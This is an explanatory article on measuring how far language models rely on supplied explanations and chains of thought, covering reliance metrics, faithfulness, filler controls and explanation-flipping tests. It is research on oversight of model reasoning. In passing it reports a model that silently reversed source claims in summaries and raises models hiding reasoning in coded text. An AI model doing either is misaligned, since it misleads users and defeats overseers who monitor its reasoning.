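# Measuring how much a model relies on the explanations it is given

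## What reliance on an explanation means

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, which lets it continue a passage or choose between possible answers to a question. In many systems, the model answers with an explanation in its input, a sentence or several paragraphs of prose meant to support the answer. Either a second model or the answering model itself wrote this text beforehand. The input also includes the question, which may be enough for the model to produce the answer without the explanation. Researchers who study reliance try to measure how much the answer depends on the explanation.

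A model's reliance on an explanation matters to anyone who wants to learn about the model from that explanation. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that overseers could scan explanations for signs of racial bias, deception or power-seeking, provided that the explanations are true to how the model works. An explanation with no connection to the answer would falsely reassure an overseer who found no such signs in it.

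### The explainer and the task model

*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) uses two models: an explainer, which writes the explanation, and a task model, which answers the question. In one example question, a person picks up a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants "a sweeter snack", and so eats the ___. The candidates are "peanuts" and "raisins". The explainer receives the question with a neutral pronoun in the blank, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Peanuts are ___ while raisins are ___", and fills the gaps. Ideally, the completed sentence is "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". The task model then receives the question together with this sentence and gives the answer.

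In this system the task model answers by scoring. It puts each candidate into the blank, attaches the explanation, and computes

φ(c, a, e) = (1/k) · log P(c_a ⊕ e)

where c_a is the question with candidate a in the blank, e is the explanation, ⊕ joins the two strings, and k is the length of the result. The explainer fills in several templates per question, so without further training the task model adds up the scores over all the explanations and picks the candidate with the higher total. Dropping e from the formula gives the context-only baseline, the same task model with no explanation at all.

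A model trained on a large amount of text has very probably already seen text that mentions that raisins are sweet. It may choose "raisins" because the explanation supplied the contrast or because the question alone was enough. The output is the same in both cases, which makes reliance on the explanation difficult to measure.

### Three arrangements

There are other ways to combine a question, an explanation and an answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) writes these combinations using I for the input, R for the rationale (the explanation) and O for the output.

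In an explanation-only pipeline (I→R; R→O), one model writes an explanation from the input and a separate model answers from the explanation without seeing the input. The input can affect the answer only through the explanation, so people have described such pipelines as faithful by construction. However, a good explanation is often a bad substitute for the question. In the snack example, the task model would be told that peanuts are salty and raisins are sweet, but not that anybody wanted something sweet. Wiegreffe and colleagues make the same point with a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human-written explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. Choosing between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from that explanation alone is a different task from answering the question.

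They also measured how much accuracy is lost when the answering model sees only the explanation and not the input, using human-written explanations so that poor machine writing could not be the cause. Adding the input raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and from 68.6% to 80.8% on two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with explanations. On E-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gain was only about one point (97.7% to 98.7%), probably because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. Even in a strict pipeline, the decision may be made before any text exists, because an explainer that has to argue for an answer must first settle on one, at least implicitly.

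A joint model (I→OR) maps the input to an answer and an explanation together. These models are fluent and accurate, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn to label and explain equally well without the two skills sharing any information. If the model produces the answer first, editing the explanation afterwards can't change the answer.

The remaining arrangement, input plus explanation (IR→O), is the one in the snack example. The model can reach its answer directly from the question or through the explanation, and an experimenter can replace the explanation before the model answers while leaving everything else unchanged. The explanation-only pipeline allows the same edit, but the model there can't see the question, so the result is little evidence of which route a model would take if it had both. In the joint model that answers first, editing the explanation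 isn't useful because the answer has already been produced. How much the model relies on the explanation is therefore an open empirical matter only when the answer comes last and the model can still see the question.

Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, belongs with input plus explanation because the reasoning comes first, even though a single model writes both. Siegel and colleagues distinguish "explain-then-predict" from "predict-then-explain" and class chain of thought as the former. An experimenter can stop the model when the chain is complete, change a step, and have the model continue to an answer from the altered text. A complication specific to chain of thought is that the same network produces the chain and the answer, so anything it can work out from the question alone may have shaped both.

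### Reliance as a change under intervention

Agreement between a model's answer and an explanation is too weak a test of reliance, because the model can reach the answer by a shortcut from the input that happens to agree with the intermediate text (*Breaking the Chain*, 2026). For example, a model that picks "raisins" from the question alone still agrees with a sentence about sweet raisins. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) likewise objects to consistency as a criterion, since a consistent chain may be a justification after the fact. Under its stronger criterion, the experimenter replaces the middle step of a chain with one that does not follow from the problem, then checks whether the conclusion follows from the problem or from the replacement.

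Reliance, then, is how much the task model's answer changes when someone changes the explanation and holds the input fixed. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, write this down for chains of thought, and their notation covers a separate explainer equally well. Let x be the input, c the original explanation, c′ the altered one, and a the answer that the model gave with c in view. Let z = P(a | x, c) be the probability of that answer before the change and z′ = P(a | x, c′) its probability afterwards. They read the change in three ways:

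- the drop in probability, Δp = z − z′
- the drop in log-probability, Δlog p = log z − log z′
- the changed answer, Φ, which is 1 if some other option is now the most probable and 0 otherwise

The readings can disagree, as an example with three imaginary task models shows. Each model answers the snack question, and an experimenter reverses the explanation so that it describes peanuts as sweet and raisins as salty. The numbers below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

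| Invented model | P("raisins"), original explanation | P("raisins"), reversed explanation | Δp | Δlog p | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1 |

Model A relies on the explanation most if we measure the drop in probability, but model C does if we measure the drop in log-probability, because it lost a larger fraction of its original probability. If we count only changed answers, A does not rely on the explanation at all, while B, whose probability barely moved, counts as relying on it fully. Siegel and colleagues likewise criticise yes-or-no measures in a related kind of test for counting a shift from 49% to 51% as an effect but not a shift from 1% to 49%.

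Resck and colleagues prefer the log-probability version because z limits how far the plain probability can fall, as the table also shows. An unsure model therefore cannot score high on Δp, however closely it follows the text. In their data, the choice of measure mattered less than the invented case suggests. The two continuous measures ranked individual answers almost identically (rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00), and every pair of measures had a correlation of at least 0.67. Other papers have each chosen one measure. *LIFT* (2025) scores each step of a chain by the drop in log-probability when that step changes. *RFEval* (2026) counts a change of stance, either in the answer or in the reasoning that the model writes after the altered text.

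A reliance score also depends on how the explanation is edited. Suppose that model A would give "raisins" a probability of 0.88 without an explanation (again an invented figure). Deleting the explanation then lowers the probability of "raisins" by 0.02, while reversing the explanation lowers it by 0.30. Both figures are correct, because the true explanation added almost nothing to what the question already supplied, but a false one could still shift the answer. A statement that a model "does not rely on" its explanations therefore means little unless it specifies the edit.

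*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the word "reliance" differently. Its "draft reliance" measure compares two answers that a model gives after the same altered draft, one immediately and one after further writing. The score is 1 if the answers match. A model that ignored the draft both times would also score 1, which is presumably why the paper adds a second measure, of whether the answer agrees with the altered draft's conclusion. Since reliance is measured with the question held fixed, it does not by itself separate the question's direct effect, which bypasses the explanation, from its indirect effect, which passes through the explanation.

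### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Reliance is easy to confuse with three other properties of an explanation, the broadest of which is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. The remark about salty peanuts, for example, is plausible whether or not the task model used it. The paper imagines a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The paper also argues that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation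 matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Utility is how much an explanation improves the task model's accuracy. It is closer to reliance but still separate, because it measures only the net change in correct answers. If explanations correct ten answers out of a hundred and make ten others wrong, utility is zero even though twenty answers changed. An explanation can also raise both utility and reliance by simply stating the answer. This problem is known as label leakage, and *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tries to correct for it.

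An explanation can be useful to a person without being faithful to how the system made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system decided.

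Siegel and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful when the model's prediction depends on it, and explanatorily faithful when it reflects how the model reached its decision. Reliance measures causal faithfulness, which requires at least that the explanation come before the answer. Explanatory faithfulness can hold even when the explanation comes afterwards. Siegel and colleagues test for it by altering the question. In one of their examples, Llama2 70B judged whether horses pulling a carriage were scrawny, and gave a probability of 75% to "neutral", meaning that the text did not settle the question. When "joyous" was inserted before "horses", the model gave 94.4% to "contradiction", and its explanation now mentioned that the horses were joyous. The explanation thus named a word that had changed the prediction, even though the model made the prediction before explaining it.

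An explanation can be accurate even if the model's answer does not depend on it. For example, a model might choose "raisins" because its training linked raisins with sweetness, then write that raisins are sweet. A model may also depend on its text while using the words in a way a human reader would not recognise, through gradual drift in meaning or a hidden code. Siegel and colleagues give this as a reason to measure accuracy and reliance separately.

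Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint in the prompt could change the answer through the chain of thought even when the chain never mentioned the hint. They call such a chain incomplete and argue that the omission alone does not prove it unfaithful. Resck and colleagues accordingly treat their own measure as one facet of faithfulness. It shows whether the answer depends on the chain, but not whether the chain reveals everything behind the answer.

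Easy questions also make it harder to tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compared 62 models and found that those imitating human explanations scored about as well on explanatory tests as those trained to follow instructions. They suggest that when a problem has one natural solution, a competent model's faithful explanation may be the same as the plausible one. Almost anyone would explain the choice in the snack question by taste, so giving the right explanation doesn't show that a model has any insight into its own workings.

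No one can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the resulting conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier called for measuring faithfulness by degree, because they thought almost no explanation could pass a yes-or-no test. A drop in probability is still a proxy, but it does provide a graded measure.

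### Explicit and implicit reasoning

If the answer does not come through the text, it comes from elsewhere in the model, which is usually called implicit reasoning. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from explicit reasoning in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In explicit reasoning, a model generates written steps y₁…y_T from the input x, then draws its answer from a distribution π(a | x, y₁…y_T). In implicit reasoning, the intermediate steps are internal states h₁…h_L that never appear as text, and the answer comes from π(a | x, h₁…h_L).

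The first formula conditions the answer on the written steps y, but the distribution can be the same for every y, so the steps need not affect the answer. Stricter definitions work better for studying reliance, and a single answer can draw on both kinds of reasoning they distinguish. Explicit reasoning is written out and affects the answer through the written text. Implicit reasoning is computation that leads from input to answer without going through that text.

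Low reliance is evidence that the text made little difference under a certain edit. It doesn't establish that the model reasoned silently, because other processes could produce the same result. If the experimenter reverses the snack explanation and "raisins" stays at 0.90, the model may have made something like the comparison of tastes internally. It may also have learned a simple association between "sweeter" and "raisins", which is hardly reasoning. Or it may have processed the false sentence and discounted it as a mistake, in which case the text did enter the computation.

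The explanation and the model's stored knowledge may each be enough to produce the answer, so removing either one alone changes nothing. Siegel, Heess and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own test, where inserting a second good reason beside an existing one has little effect even if the model gives both equal weight.

Telling these apart requires evidence from inside the model, which can also be inconclusive. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven analyses of the internal workings behind models' responses to hints that appealed to an authority, and none isolated a compact mechanism. They decline to conclude from this that no such mechanism exists or that the written reasoning was unfaithful.

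Paranjape and colleagues face the same uncertainty with their own system. Explanations helped less after they fine-tuned the task model (trained it further on examples of the task). They take this to suggest that "some of the reasoning is still learned implicitly by the task model", but when discussing a related result they write that the task model "may be directly fitting the data". The first description implies that the model reasons without writing the reasoning down, while the second could also apply to a model that does not reason and has only learned patterns in the dataset.

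## Comparing accuracy with and without explanations

The simplest way to test explanations is to run the task model once with them and once on the questions alone (the context-only baseline). The difference in accuracy is the utility of the explanations. This method doesn't require editing text or having access to the model's internals, but it is less clear how the difference relates to the model's reliance on the explanations.

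### An early comparison on CommonsenseQA

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) was the first well-known paper to use this comparison. It tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Crowd workers were paid to explain the correct answers, which produced the CoS-E dataset that Wiegreffe and colleagues later used. Rajani and colleagues then trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to write similar explanations from the question and the answer choices, without being told which answer was correct. The task model was BERT, a classifier that scored one choice at a time, given the question and the explanation.

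BERT alone answered 63.8% of the development questions correctly, and with GPT's explanations it answered 72.6%. Rajani and colleagues trained separate classifiers with and without explanations, so this gain of almost nine points includes whatever BERT learned from explanations during training, as well as the effect of having them at test time. A third classifier, trained on the human explanations but given none at test time, answered 65.5% correctly. Its 1.7-point gain over BERT alone, about 16 of the 950 questions, must have come from training or from chance.

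Accuracy rose to 89.8% when BERT had the human explanations at test time as well. But the workers knew the correct answer when they wrote the explanations, and 58% of the explanations contained that answer. When BERT had only the explanations that shared no word with any answer choice, about 23% of the total, accuracy was 67.6%. Label leakage probably accounts for much of the difference, although BERT also had far fewer explanations.

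The gain from GPT's explanations disappeared on a harder version of the test with five choices per question instead of three. BERT scored 56.7% without explanations and 55.7% with them. Rajani and colleagues found that when BERT answered wrongly, the explanation often contained the correct answer. One question asked where to store spare linens near your socks, and the explanation named a dresser drawer as the only possible place, but BERT chose another answer. A case like this is better evidence of low reliance than the one-point drop in average accuracy, because it shows the model failing to follow a specific explanation.

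### Contrastive explanations

Paranjape and colleagues made a cleaner comparison two years later. In their zero-shot tests, the same GPT2-XL model, with no training on the task, scored the candidate answers with and without explanations. The two main datasets were Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences like the snack question, and PIQA, which asks which of two methods would achieve a physical goal.

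Paranjape and colleagues chose contrastive explanations after a pilot study in which ten people answered 100 questions and explained their choices in their own words. The participants explicitly contrasted the two candidate answers in 76% of the Winogrande questions and 64% of the PIQA questions. Three annotators then explained 250 more questions, and the researchers turned every sentence pattern they used at least ten times into a template. The templates compare the candidates by properties such as size, location and use, or preferences when the candidates are people.

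The explainer was BART-Large, T5-Large or T5-11B, all of which can fill gaps in a text. Its input had a neutral pronoun in the blank, as in the snack question, except for PIQA, where the input had both candidates joined by "or". For the fine-tuned tests, the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the task and left the explainer unchanged.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the second row, GPT2-XL generated free-form text instead of filling templates. The third row uses the method of *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020), in which a model generates clarification questions, such as what a word means, and then answers them.

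| Source of the added text | Winogrande, zero-shot | Winogrande, fine-tuned | PIQA, zero-shot | PIQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (context-only) | 54.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT2-XL, free-form | 54.9 | 77.8 | 63.9 | 80.7 |
| GPT2-XL, self-talk | 55.1 | 78.4 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
| BART-Large, contrastive | 56.8 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
| T5-Large, contrastive | 59.2 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
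| T5-11B, contrastive | 60.3 | 79.6 | 73.4 | 83.9 |

The free-form row is a rough control for the effect of longer input. Without training, free-form explanations added 0.1 points on Winogrande and 1.3 on PIQA, so length alone can't account for the gains from contrastive explanations.

T5-11B has about seven times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, so its explanations may have helped by supplying facts that GPT2-XL lacked. This is plausible for Winogrande, where explanations from BART-Large, which has fewer than half of GPT2-XL's parameters, raised accuracy by only 2.0 points, compared with 5.5 for T5-11B. On PIQA, BART-Large's explanations raised accuracy by 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 for T5-11B, so most of the benefit there didn't require an explainer larger than GPT2-XL.

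### Why the gain shrinks after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning reduced the gain from T5-11B's explanations from 5.5 to 1.7 points on Winogrande and from 10.8 to 3.8 points on PIQA. When Paranjape and colleagues varied the amount of Winogrande training data, the gap between the model given explanations and the baseline was wider when there was less data. From these results, they infer that the task model learns some of the reasoning implicitly.

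A difficulty with this inference is that a model with 80% accuracy has fewer mistakes left to correct than one with 55%. One way to adjust for this is to divide the gain by the baseline's error rate:

share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanations − baseline accuracy) / (100 − baseline accuracy)

Without training, this share is 5.5/45.2, or about 12%, for Winogrande and 10.8/37.4, or about 29%, for PIQA. After fine-tuning, the shares are about 8% and 19%. The raw gains fall by roughly two thirds but the shares fall by only about one third, so the pattern that Paranjape and colleagues noticed also appears in the shares, but is weaker there.

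Even the adjusted figures may exaggerate the change. Fine-tuning presumably corrects the easier mistakes first, and a one-sentence contrast may be unable to fix the rest. The share would then shrink even if the model had not learned to reason silently.

The smaller gain could be read in two other ways. The explanation may repeat what the model learned in training, which may be only an association between words. Alternatively, the explanations may be too poor to help a model that is already right four times out of five, even if they could slightly help one that is close to guessing. Crowd workers rated explanations from questions that the system with T5-Large answered correctly and the baseline got wrong. Even in this favourable sample, they judged only 43.0% of the explanations for Winogrande and 39.4% of those for PIQA factually correct.

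Comparing explainers of different sizes partly tests whether the fine-tuned model gained little because the explanations were poor. Replacing BART-Large with T5-11B as the explainer raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 0.7 points on Winogrande and 1.1 on PIQA, as expected if explanation quality was part of the problem. A more direct test would give the model explanations that people had checked. If these also added little, poor quality would no longer be a good reason for the small gain.

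### Models with a reasoning switch

Researchers can now make the same comparison on "hybrid" models, which have a setting that turns step-by-step reasoning on or off. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. Most of these questions need only one fact, so there is little to work out in steps. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question for 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

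Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. To summarise the benefit in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of k from 1 to N = 100, giving more weight to larger k:

Ω(N) = Σₖ k · [(ONₖ − OFFₖ) / OFFₖ] / Σₖ k

where ONₖ and OFFₖ are the pass@k values with reasoning on and off. By this measure the less capable models benefited more, which the researchers take to mean that stronger models can use their stored knowledge without reasoning. This resembles the fine-tuning result of 2021, but Ω partly builds the pattern in. Because it divides by the score without reasoning, a rise from 20% to 30% counts as a 50% improvement and a rise from 60% to 70% as only 17%.

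Turning reasoning off doesn't always produce a true context-only baseline either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. With reasoning off, the model still wrote about 4,060 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and sometimes corrected itself. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, a second language model classified 92% to 100% of such outputs as containing reasoning. The paper calls this "implicit reasoning" because it appears outside the section reserved for thinking, but it is written out, and the answer can depend on it as on any other chain of thought. Qwen3-8B solved 24% of the problems with reasoning off and 63% with it on, but this difference reflects more versus less written reasoning, since both modes contain some. This is probably less of a problem with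 short factual questions.

Training can make the baseline even less reliable by bringing back reasoning behaviour when reasoning is off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied three hybrid models after further training with reasoning off. They identified a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the two modes, then moved the trained models' activity back along it to reverse the shift caused by training. They attribute 42% to 79% of the accuracy gains to returning reasoning-mode behaviour, including more phrases typical of reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own interventions.

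A baseline that improves with training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason silently, unless someone checks that the model isn't writing out its reasoning. This problem doesn't affect Paranjape and colleagues' results, because GPT2-XL only scored the candidates and wrote nothing.

### Content or extra computation

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so any text placed before the answer lets it do more computation before answering. If that is why accuracy rises when an explanation is added, the model benefits from the extra text without relying on its meaning.

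To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Because the model's training might make it work better in reasoning mode regardless of length, they also tried the sentence once in the same mode. The longer filler did consistently better, which suggests that the extra computation helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with length up to 2,048 tokens, then declined. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also reports gains from filler tokens that level off and then reverse.

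With its real reasoning, the model reached 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions. The filler therefore recovered roughly three quarters or more of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues still credit most of the benefit of reasoning to the facts the model recalls along the way, because no amount of filler matched full reasoning on pass@k.

They also tested the recalled facts directly. They used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and remove any that merely restated the question or gave its answer. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning off. This repeats the 2021 setup, with the model supplying its own explanations. The facts raised pass@k well above the level reached with meaningless text of similar length.

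In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler instead. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than filler, so leaked answers are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that content mattered more in arithmetic. They took correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and had a language model rewrite each one at several lengths. They removed the final step so that the task model could not copy the answer. Across six models, concise versions averaging 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points compared with answering directly.

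Expanding the concise solution to about 285 words raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by another 33 points, from 48%, but raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's by only 2 points, from 97%. As with the fine-tuned GPT2-XL, much of this difference comes from how many errors were left. The longer text removed about 63% of Mistral's remaining errors and about two thirds of Qwen's, although rounding makes the second figure very approximate.

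For their filler control, Wang and Reid padded the concise solution with fluent but irrelevant text to about 119 words. This changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. On every model, accuracy was higher with a genuine explanation of about 139 words than with the padded solution, by 2 to 25 points. They describe the filler as matching the longest explanations, but the 139-word explanation is the fairer comparison because it is much closer in length.

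Supplied text may affect a model differently from text it would have written itself, so Wang and Reid also compared pairs of a model's own attempts at the same problem. In each pair, the longer attempt had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one, and a language model had judged that both followed the same plan. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, the longer attempts of 13 independently trained reasoning models were on average 0.5 points less accurate, practically no difference. For five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer attempts were 1.9 points more accurate. The extra text in these models' successful attempts more often contained checks of the result, while plain elaboration made no difference in any family.

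The two papers' filler results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments were different. Gekhman and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning with filler, on questions that were hard because they required recalling a fact. Wang and Reid added filler to a solution that already contained the necessary steps. Extra computation may help a model recall a fact but be of little use once the steps are written out. In either case, a simple comparison of accuracy with and without explanations doesn't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its length, so filler of the same length is a better baseline than no text.

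### Gains and losses that cancel

Accuracy also hides changes that offset one another. Suppose that adding explanations to N questions corrects r answers, spoils m answers that were right, and replaces w wrong answers with different wrong ones. Then

accuracy gain = (r − m)/N

share of answers changed = (r + m + w)/N

The second quantity is the changed-answer measure of reliance, Φ, which here is how often the model's answer changes when the explanation is deleted, averaged over the questions. It can't be smaller than the size of the gain, but it can be much larger. A large gain therefore means that the added text changed many answers, but a small gain is possible whether it changed many or few. Researchers who have run both conditions can report both figures from the data they already have.

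A net change in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. *Rainier* (2022) is a system that generates background knowledge for a question-answering model. Among the generated statements that people rated, 420 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 246 did the reverse, so 666 changed answers produced a net improvement of 174. The raters did not know which statements had helped the model, yet they called 84% of the corrective ones helpful and 62% of the damaging ones harmful. The model's answers thus mostly moved in the direction that a human reader would expect from the text.

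In other systems, the losses in accuracy depend less on what the explanation says. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) reports that people considered 93% of the corrective statements helpful but only 39% of the damaging ones harmful. The self-talk researchers examined clarifications that had spoiled a correct answer and found that most were irrelevant, garbled or insufficient. A model can evidently depend on an explanation without following any reason in it. About 12% of the damaging clarifications pointed to another acceptable answer, so some of the recorded losses were not real mistakes.

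Chains of thought can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which the reasoning model R1-32B answered a competition problem correctly, but got it wrong when allowed to reason for longer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. On one counting problem, it reached the correct total of 220, decided it might have overcounted, and changed its answer to 198.

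A model can rely heavily on explanations even when they improve its accuracy only modestly. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 random CommonsenseQA questions to make them misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. The original explanations had raised accuracy by only ten points, from a baseline of 50% without explanations. However, the paper mentions a model "trained on misleading explanations", so the classifier may also have seen false text during training, which would make the drop harder to interpret.

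## Reversing or falsifying the explanation

Rajani and colleagues rewrote explanations for only 50 questions by hand to make them misleading. Paranjape and colleagues could produce misleading explanations automatically for whole datasets, because nearly all their templates name both candidate answers and swapping the two names reverses the contrast. If accuracy then falls, some of the task model's answers must have depended on which candidate the explanation favoured.

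### The flip test on the snack question

The explainer first completes its template as usual with "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". The experimenter then swaps the two snacks to get "Raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet" and leaves the question unchanged. The speaker still wants a sweeter snack, so anyone who believes the new sentence should choose peanuts. The dataset still counts "raisins" as correct, so a model that follows the reversed explanation loses a point on this question.

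The paper's example of a flipped sentence, "raisins are sweet while peanuts are salty", is wrong because it only reorders the clauses and still supports raisins. The error is probably confined to the example, since the surrounding text describes a real swap and most people who judged the flipped sentences thought they favoured the other answer.

The scoring formula shows what has to happen for GPT2-XL, the task model, to change its answer. The explanation comes after the completed question, so, leaving aside the division by length,

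log P(c_a ⊕ e) = log P(c_a) + log P(e | c_a)

The context-only baseline uses only the first term. The second term is the log-probability of the explanation with candidate a in the blank, and it affects the choice only if the explanation is more probable after one candidate than after the other.

Suppose the question alone favours "raisins" by 1.0 and the original explanation adds 0.6, for a total margin of 1.6 (invented figures). If the reversed explanation favours "peanuts" by 0.6, the margin shrinks to 0.4 and the answer is still "raisins". If the question alone had favoured "raisins" by only 0.4, the same reversal would have changed the answer. The flip test therefore detects an explanation's influence only when the question alone leaves the choice fairly close.

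### Recalculating the drop

The table gives accuracy in percent with T5-11B as the explainer. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Context-only | Original explanations | Reversed explanations | Drop, in points | Reversed minus context-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, zero-shot | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 2.7 | +2.8 |
| Winogrande, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 3.5 | −1.8 |
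| PIQA, zero-shot | 62.6 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.9 | +6.9 |
| PIQA, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 83.9 | 81.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 |

Paranjape and colleagues report that accuracy falls less after fine-tuning. In percentage points, that is true of PIQA but not of Winogrande, where the drop grows from 2.7 to 3.5. The same is true of the other two explainers, although with BART-Large the two Winogrande drops are nearly equal (2.9 and 3.0).

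The paper reports the drops in accuracy as relative percentages, so its largest, "up to 8%", is a fall of 5.3 percentage points. Dividing by accuracy makes the same fall look smaller for a more accurate model, which favours the claim about fine-tuning. Even so, the relative drop for T5-11B on Winogrande rises slightly, from 4.5% to 4.7%.

More surprisingly, GPT2-XL without fine-tuning did better with reversed explanations than with no explanation (the context-only baseline), by 2.8 points on Winogrande and 6.9 on PIQA. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the direction of the contrast. Length is an unlikely source, since the free-form explanations helped so little. Perhaps any sentence that mentions taste helps the model connect the candidates with "sweeter", whichever snack it calls sweet. On two smaller pronoun tests, however, the Winograd Schema Challenge and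 Winogender, accuracy with reversed explanations was 0.4 and 1.0 points below the baseline.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the contrast's direction from the effect of its words. If the reversed direction lowers accuracy by as much as the original direction raises it, the midpoint between the two accuracies estimates the score with the same words but no direction. For Winogrande without fine-tuning, the midpoint is about 4.2 points above the baseline, and direction adds only 1.3 or 1.4 more. After fine-tuning, the midpoint is level with the baseline, and direction accounts for the whole gain of 1.7 points. On PIQA, fine-tuning reduces the part unrelated to direction from about 8.9 points to 2.4, but the directional part only from about 2.0 to 1.5.

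If this is roughly right, fine-tuning mostly removed the benefit that did not depend on direction. The smaller gain from explanations after fine-tuning would then be poor evidence that the model had stopped following the contrast. But the assumption of equal gains and losses is doubtful. Reversed sentences are often false, and a model that discounts false text would lose less from the reversal than it gained from the original. The calculation would then understate how much direction matters.

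### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

When the model still answers "raisins" after the reversal, it may have ignored the explanation or discounted it as false. GPT2-XL has no separate step for rejecting a claim, but its scoring can have a similar effect, because an absurd sentence is improbable after either candidate and this shared penalty cancels out when the two are compared.

Newer models can often recognise a bad explanation when asked to. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) has models judge whether a reason explains an assertion. When the assertion or the reason was false, Qwen3-14B correctly rejected the explanation 94% of the time and Qwen3-32B 90%. However, Llama3-1B, a very small model, reached 93%, and a model that rejected nearly everything would score just as high, so these scores are limited evidence of the ability. Even a model that can recognise a false reason when asked may not check the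 explanations in its input when answering a question.

There is better evidence that models can process a text and then override it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in a central claim, which the model either agreed with or did not. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people rate highly, Tulu-3 70B reported the opposite of the source without saying so in 46.9% of its summaries on safety-related topics, up from 6.2% before that stage. A model can hardly reverse a claim it has not processed. Summarising differs from answering questions, though, because a summary should report its source, while a model that disregards a false hint when answering a question has done nothing wrong.

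If the task model writes text, its response can help show whether it rejected an explanation or ignored it. *RFEval* inserts faulty reasoning into a model's own chain of thought. When the model's answer departs from that reasoning, *RFEval* treats the response as coherent if the model points out the flaw, and as a break in the reasoning if it switches without comment. The 2021 flip test provides no such evidence because GPT2-XL wrote no text.

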